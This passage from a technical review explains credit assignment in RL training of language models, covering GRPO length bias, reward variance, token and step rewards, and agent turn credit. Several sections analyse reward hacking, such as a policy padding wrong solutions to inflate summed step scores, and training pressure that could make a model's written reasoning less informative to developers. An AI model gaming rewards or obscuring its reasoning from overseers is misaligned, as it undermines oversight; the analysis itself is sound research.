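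They acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's judgements against people's or study overoptimization. Overoptimization matters here because a method that raises the proxy reward faster could also sooner reach the point where the quality of the responses starts to decline.

Better-tuned versions of PPO have since done well. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues got a win rate of nearly 80% from PPO on summaries with a policy of the same size. That is slightly above RLOO's 77.9%, though the two numbers come from separate evaluations. The result suggests that PPO's deficit on this task came largely from how the RLOO team set up PPO.

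The other replies come mostly from work on verifiable rewards. Qi and colleagues compared their repaired value network with Dr. GRPO using the same total number of responses for each, so the value network's good results didn't come from extra sampling. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt, so it saw a sixteenth as many prompts per update as the value network did. The repaired value network also helped when the reward came from a grading rubric, which is closer to RLHF than a maths check is.

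Venkatraman and colleagues observe that methods without a value network often do better than methods whose value network fits poorly, which is probably the fairest reading of the 2024 results too. Those results show that equal credit is good enough for short responses from a strong policy and that a bad value network is worse than none, but not that better credit would be useless.

### When all the responses score alike

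Learning can also stall because the rewards hardly differ. The extreme case is GRPO's advantage collapse, where all the rewards in a group are equal. A reward model almost never gives exactly equal scores, but it can give nearly equal ones.

Suppose the policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and a single weight controls the choice. The gradient is the product of the two probabilities and the difference in rewards. If one reward model scores the responses 1 and 0, the gradient is 0.25. If another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.005. Both models rank the responses correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. But the policy learns much more slowly from the second, because the gradient is 50 times smaller.

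Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through *reward variance*, which measures how much the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt differ. It is a different quantity from the noise in the gradient. High gradient noise slows learning, whereas high reward variance usually speeds it up. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

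$$v^{-1/3},$$

where $v$ is the average reward variance at the start. If $v$ is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The gradient is small at first, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly either, because its own rate of change is small too.

They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using RLOO and a strong public reward model as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of responses. They also made a flattened copy of the gold reward, which ranked every pair correctly but separated the scores much less. All the rewards were on a common scale.

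| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the flattened reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell, as in other cases of overoptimization.

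After one epoch, the improvement in gold reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83, with accuracy at −0.40 and with a combination of the two at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of which the team had deliberately made flat, so they are better evidence that flat rewards slow training than that accuracy is unimportant. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and did not improve the gold reward.

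The theory assumes exact gradients and tiny steps, and it leaves out optimizers such as Adam, which, as Wei and colleagues note, largely cancel out the size of the gradient. But the slowdown did appear in ordinary training with sampled responses.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't solve the problem, because it enlarges meaningless small differences as much as meaningful ones. If four responses score 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499, their GRPO advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as if the scores had been 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Wei's team avoided the division in their main control experiments for this reason, noting that with continuous rewards the standard deviations of different groups can differ by orders of magnitude. Reward models also produce continuous scores, so the same concern applies to RLHF.

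A flat reward would slow training even if every response were one token long, so it isn't a credit assignment problem. The slowdown is worst before training has changed the policy, so it isn't non-stationarity either. A flat reward doesn't affect best-of-$n$ sampling, which depends only on how the responses are ranked.

But it does make failed runs harder to diagnose. In the table, training the reward model on the policy's own responses doubled the reward variance. If a stalled run improves after the reward model is trained on new comparisons, this may be because the new model separates the policy's responses more clearly, not because the old one had become inaccurate as the policy changed.

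### How averaging over length favors long mistakes

Equal credit can also change how long the responses are, because of a detail in the way most software averages the loss. GRPO averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over responses. A response with advantage $A_i$ and $|y_i|$ tokens therefore contributes

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}).$$

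If a correct response has an advantage of 1, each token gets a weight of 0.01 when the response has 100 tokens and 0.001 when it has 1,000, so training favors short correct responses. For a wrong response with an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.01 and −0.001, so training penalizes long wrong responses less than short ones.

Liu and colleagues point out that the division by length is not part of the policy gradient. They found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including the widely used TRL and OpenRLHF, so it can affect RLHF too. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

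The bias is easy to remove. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, although *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's changes make the gradient noisier. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. If a group has one response of 100 tokens and another of 1,000, every token gets a weight of 1/1,100.

To measure the effect, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with checked answers. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off. Dr. GRPO prevented this further growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. Researchers had often taken longer responses as a sign that a model was learning to reason more deeply. This experiment suggests that the averaging caused part of the growth, but not all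 of it, since responses also lengthened under Dr. GRPO.

Training on wrong responses seems to make outputs longer. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones.

The size of the bias is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is modest in GRPO, because correct and wrong responses roughly balance within each update, but stronger in GSPO. By the same reasoning, the bias should lengthen responses when the policy mostly fails and shorten them when it mostly succeeds. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to school maths problems grew from 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later, while correct ones stayed at 212. This fits the predicted pattern, but the increase is only 5% and was measured on 100 test problems.

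*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones under GRPO. A gap like this is weak evidence of bias, since responses to hard problems tend to be both long and wrong.

Some growth in length must have other causes. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training models with up to a trillion parameters, responses kept growing even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly, where the averaging bias would favor shorter responses. The paper suggests that the policy learns to treat extra tokens as a safer way to earn reward, a habit that presumably spreads from harder questions. In another of its experiments, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The fault was in the reward, because its format rule allowed the model to keep writing after its answer. Requiring the response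 to end at the answer fixed the problem.

### Pressure on reasoning that nobody scores

Many models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, and a developer may score only the answer. If every token in the response gets equal credit, the score still affects the reasoning, because a low score makes both the reasoning and the answer less likely.

Suppose a reward model gives 0 to flattering answers and 1 to all others. In half of the policy's responses, the reasoning mentions that the user wants praise. The policy flatters the user in 80% of those responses and 20% of the rest, so the average reward is 0.2 with the mention and 0.8 without it. With a baseline of 0.5, the mention has an expected advantage of −0.3. Training therefore makes the mention rarer, even though the reasoning isn't part of the reward model's input.

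More precise credit assignment would not prevent this. The mention leads to worse answers, so −0.3 is its true advantage, and a perfect value network would assign the same penalty with less noise. If the mention had no effect on the answer, its expected update would be zero.

The reasoning can also change because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. When the policy learns to avoid certain words in its answers, those words may become less common in its reasoning, whether or not using them there affected the score. This is a problem for developers who read the reasoning to find out why a model behaves a certain way, because the reasoning could become less informative while the behavior stays the same. The example shows only the direction of the pressure, and the strength of that pressure in a real run would depend on the model and the reward.

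A developer could leave the reasoning tokens out of the update. The answer's score would then no longer affect them directly, but the policy would also stop learning which reasoning leads to good answers. Training on the answer tokens would still change the reasoning somewhat, because the same weights produce both.

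## Rewards for tokens, steps and turns

Equal credit is noisy, and value networks often fail to capture the difference between one step and the next. Developers can instead give each token, step or turn its own reward. But these rewards may not add up to the reward the developer wanted, or they may come from a scorer that can't evaluate unfinished work. They can also give the policy something new to exploit.

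### Splitting up the reward model's score

RED (reward redistribution), first called R3HF, needs no new labels and no extra training. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, run the existing reward model on every partial response and credit each token with the change in score that it causes:

$$\tilde r_t = r_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - r_\phi(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the policy answers in four tokens, with these invented scores:

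| Text so far | Reward model's score | RED credit for the newest token | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.1 | | |
| "It" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "It is" | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| "It is Canberra" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "It is Canberra." | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The credits add up to 0.7, which is the final score minus the score for the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to it, so subtracting it doesn't change the best policy. RED is a form of potential-based shaping, with the reward model's score as the potential, and it uses RUDDER's idea of rewarding changes in a predicted return. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, another version of the paper, includes an example answer to the question of whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The answer scores 0.80, and its first word, "Yes", gets 0.40 of that.

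With $\lambda = 1$ and an accurate value network, RED would leave every advantage in PPO unchanged, because PPO would subtract the network's estimate of the credit still to come. RED can therefore help only when the value network is inaccurate or $\lambda$ is below 1. At the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, the final score barely affects the advantages of early tokens in a long response, so immediate credit could make a large difference.

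Li's team added RED to PPO and tested it on question answering and summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the results with the supervised model's responses. A method's "lead" below is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

| Task and model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, RED | GPT-4 lead, PPO | GPT-4 lead, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
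| Questions, Llama 3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.22 | 0.22 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, Llama 3 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.62 | 1.67 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The reward model's score rose in all six comparisons, though only from 0.218 to 0.222 in one. GPT-4's evaluations clearly improved in three comparisons and hardly changed in the others. On questions with Llama 3, the reward model's score rose a lot but GPT-4's evaluation did not improve, which is how overoptimization begins.

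On a task with separate reward models for helpfulness and harm, adding RED to RLOO raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44% to 37%. With PPO, that share rose or held steady in all four comparisons.

Splitting the score poorly can apparently be worse than not splitting it. Another method splits the score according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much its output draws on each token. On the question task, this method did worse than plain PPO, which does not split the score, with both models that Li's team tried. With Llama 3, it lost 52.5% of comparisons with the supervised model, while PPO lost 25.5%.

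Li and colleagues argue that the reward needn't be split accurately among tokens. They added random noise to the token credits, adjusted the last credit to keep the total the same, and still got better results than with a single final reward. But unlike random noise, a systematic error, such as low scores for all unfinished text, doesn't average out over many responses.

### Scoring unfinished responses

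RED assumes that a reward model's scores for partial responses are meaningful, but standard training doesn't ensure this. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give partial ones any score. It could score every partial response 0 and still fit the human comparisons perfectly. RED would then give all the credit to the last token, as ordinary RLHF does.

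Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven ordinary reward models on preference data and measured how often they picked the better of two responses. Their accuracy was 84% to 94% with complete responses, but only 48% to 60% with just the first half of each response. Guessing would give 50%.

Other measurements look more favorable. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), the score of a response's first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with its final score, but some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found that the correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third, on 50 prompts. Both correlations appear to pool different prompts, so they can be high because some prompts get higher scores throughout. Credit assignment requires distinguishing between responses to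 the same prompt, which Nikulkov tested. *TreeBoN* (2024) found that scores fluctuate from sentence to sentence and that a low partial score can precede a high final one.

In the "leave me alone?" summary that Huang's team logged, RED would give the question mark a reward of 2.07, more than three times the score of the finished summary.

Nikulkov's remedy adds two terms to the reward model's loss. One pulls each partial score towards the final score, and the other towards the score one token later. These are the Monte Carlo and temporal-difference targets used to train value networks. Accuracy on half-responses rose to between 58% and 89%, and accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. When a response listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the new model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number.

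In PPO, this reward model could also serve as the value network, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%. The trained policy was only as good as before, even though the reward model scored partial responses better.

Developers can also compute token rewards from a model trained with DPO, using the log-ratio of its probabilities to the reference policy's. Reinforced Token Optimization, described in *ARCA* (2026), trains the policy on these rewards with PPO. In Nikulkov's tests, DPO-style reward models judged 74% to 80% of half-responses correctly and 78% to 84% of complete ones, where ordinary reward models did much better.

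### Labels for spans and steps

People can also judge parts of a response directly. If an explanation of opportunity cost has a clear definition but a factual error two sentences later, a labeler can mark only the error. Li and colleagues note that earlier work trained rewards for short segments this way, but the labeling takes a lot of human effort.

For reasoning, developers usually train a *process reward model*, which scores each step. Zhang's 2026 survey of credit assignment for language models describes how Math-Shepherd labeled steps for training without human annotators. The method sampled several continuations from each step and marked the step correct if enough of them reached the right answer. Developers can then use the model's scores to locate a mistake. According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), a method called VPPO finds the first wrong step in a failed response, rewards the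 steps before it and penalizes the rest.

Step scores don't generally add up to the final reward, so a policy trained on their sum can exploit the difference. Suppose a correct solution has three steps that each score 0.9, for a total of 2.7. A wrong solution scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for a total of 2.0. If the policy pads the wrong solution with two harmless steps that score 0.9 each, the total rises to 3.8. PURE, one of the methods in the survey, replaces the sum with the lowest score from a step onwards. The padded solution then gets 0.2 and the correct one 0.9. However, a single badly judged step can decide the credit for everything before it.

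Another option is to reward the *change* in estimated success after each step, as RED does with the reward model's score. Padding then gets no reward unless it wrongly raises the estimate.

Partial credit can keep a policy from learning the whole task, even when every score is accurate. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained models to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each constraint satisfied could teach the policy only the easy one. Rewarding only outputs that satisfied both could teach both, as long as the policy sometimes produced such an output by chance.

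*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) reports a cleaner success, because it kept the rewards the same and changed only which tokens received them. In its instruction-following task, each prompt had five to thirteen constraints, each with its own reward. The usual approach gives every token the sum of all the advantages. Sending each reward to its relevant tokens instead raised IFBench scores by 2.4 points for one model and 3.2 for another. On database queries, which had only three rewards, the gains were 1.3 and 1.6 points.

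### Replacing an action and comparing the outcomes

Counterfactual methods estimate what would have happened if the policy had acted differently. The simplest removes one step and measures how much the chance of success falls. These credits may not add up to the total reward. If a solution needs both of two steps, removing either one loses the whole reward of 1, so each step gets 1 and the total is 2. If either step alone would have been enough, both get 0.

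Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this by averaging a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Both steps then get 0.5 in either case, and the credits always add up to the reward. Calculating them exactly requires a result for every subset of steps, or 1,024 subsets for ten steps and about a billion for thirty, so SCAR, which applies Shapley values to language models, estimates them from samples.

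*ForkGRPO* (2026) used a method similar to VinePPO's sampled continuations to check how often equal credit has the wrong sign. It studied diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In successful responses, about 1% to 5% of segments lowered the expected reward, yet equal credit would have reinforced them. The opposite error, penalizing a useful segment in a failed response, was more common. Some of these cases may be sampling noise, but they fit the theory that equal credit is right only on average.

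### Why longer tasks need finer credit

By the survey's estimates, the problem is larger when a language model works as an agent, calling tools and reading results over many turns.

| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Early RLHF response | 1 | About 500 |
| Competition maths | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Web browsing | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software engineering | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
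| Operating a desktop computer | 50–100 or more | 200,000–1,000,000 |

When the only reward comes at the end, a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of sensible actions after it. The noise usually grows with the number of actions, although Zhang cautions that no single formula fits every task. The survey cites RAGEN, a study in which agents trained on one score per episode began repeating the same safe actions.

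An agent's environment also makes credit harder to measure. Zhang's survey covers 56 credit-assignment methods published between January 2024 and July 2026. Of these, 21 are for reasoning, 31 are for agents or both, and 4 are for teams of agents. Their techniques include sampled continuations, value networks, Shapley values, and language models that criticize each turn. Many of the agent methods assign credit from the text log of a finished run, and Zhang proves that such a log may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt.

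Suppose an agent restarts a server in half of its runs, and every run succeeds. It restarts the server exactly when a warning light is on, but the log doesn't record the light. Perhaps those runs would have failed without the restart, and restarting would have been harmless in the others. Or perhaps the restarts were unnecessary, and restarting without a warning would have made the run fail. Both explanations produce the same log. But under the first, the agent would succeed in 100% of runs if it always restarted and 50% if it never did, while under the second, these rates would be reversed.

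Restoring the exact earlier state solves the problem, because a researcher can then try both actions from the same point, keep the later policy and the scorer the same, and average the difference in their scores. Restoring the state is fairly easy for a single written response but much harder when a website has changed or a database has hidden contents.

Despite this proof, the policy gradient remains correct on average over many runs. During training, the policy samples each action at random given everything in its context, so a hidden state can influence the choice only through that context. The proof is a concern for methods that judge recorded actions afterwards, especially those that ask a language model to imagine the alternative. Their credits may still be useful for training, but they are predictions of what an action caused, not measurements.

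### How researchers test these methods

Assigning credit more finely often requires extra computation, so a fair comparison has to count it. Zhang audited 42 of the 56 methods and found that 40 had been compared with a method that scores the whole episode. Only 19 of those comparisons fully matched the model, data and budget, and the other 21 matched them partly.

Only 21 of the 42 papers gave a direct figure for the extra computation, and 6 didn't mention it. Ten reported how much results varied across repeated training runs, while 21 reported no uncertainty. The papers aren't a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. Still, small reported gains deserve caution, particularly when they come from a single run.

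### Credit for an agent's turns

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent test of credit assignment across multiple turns. Ma's team trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks across simulated apps, and repeated each reinforcement learning run three times. AppWorld uses automatic checks to determine success. The team also ran these checks after every turn and rewarded the change in the fraction passed.

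In one example, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm and turn off two others. One attempt only reads the list of alarms, while another completes two of the three changes. Both fail, so an outcome reward gives them the same score. The progress reward gives the second attempt a higher score and credits the turns that made the changes. A successful attempt still scores higher than any failed one.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed with different ways of assigning credit.

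| Reward and credit | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, whole attempt (GRPO) | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Outcome and progress, whole attempt | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Outcome and progress, by token | 63.2 | 74.6 | 78.5 |
| Outcome and progress, by turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| By turn, discounted by 5% per turn | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

Adding progress to the total score made little difference, but crediting it to the right turn helped at every model size. Turn-level credit leaves out progress made before the turn, which the turn can't affect. This works like a baseline, so the improvement probably comes mostly from less noise. The improvement shrank as models got larger, and at 35 billion parameters RLOO reached 78.5% with the outcome reward alone.

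Token-level credit worked no better than coarser credit. The environment gave no feedback on individual tokens, so the team reduced the credit for each turn's progress evenly from one token to the next. This left no credit for the last token, even if it completed the tool call that made the progress.

Discounting hurt performance the most. It gives early turns less credit in longer attempts, so the policy learned to stop sooner and failed more of the harder tasks.

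In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied what agents learn from outcome rewards alone. They compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO, starting both versions from the same states. The trained model chose the better action in only 43% of states in FrozenLake, a grid game, and 47% in a coding task. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 66% and 67%. Training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors, and its advantage over the original shrank when it had few turns.

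More accurate credit for the final outcome might not fix this. If the policy nearly always repairs a mistake, the mistake hardly lowers the expected reward, so its true advantage is close to zero. A developer who cares about the mistake itself, perhaps because some actions can't be undone, has to change the reward.

Exact step rewards did help in FrozenLake, where the team could calculate the value of every move. GiGPO, which compares turns from different attempts that reached the same state, also helped there. In a function-calling test without exact step rewards, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO when turns were limited.

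*TRACE* (2026) rewards a search agent for each turn that makes the known correct answer more likely. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a web-research test from 30.0 to 35.5. The turn reward worked best when it had a moderate weight and was combined with the outcome reward. *VETTA* (2026) trains a value network to evaluate both turns and tokens. It shifts the token credits within each turn to average zero, so they adjust the credit of individual tokens without changing the turn's average.

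These multi-turn results all rely on automatic checks, calculated values or known answers rather than human preferences. A tutoring session or a long conversation has no such checks or answers. Zhang describes credit assignment with learned or uncertain rewards as "largely unsolved". A reward model that is unreliable at scoring half a response would also have to score half a conversation, before anyone knows how the user will reply.
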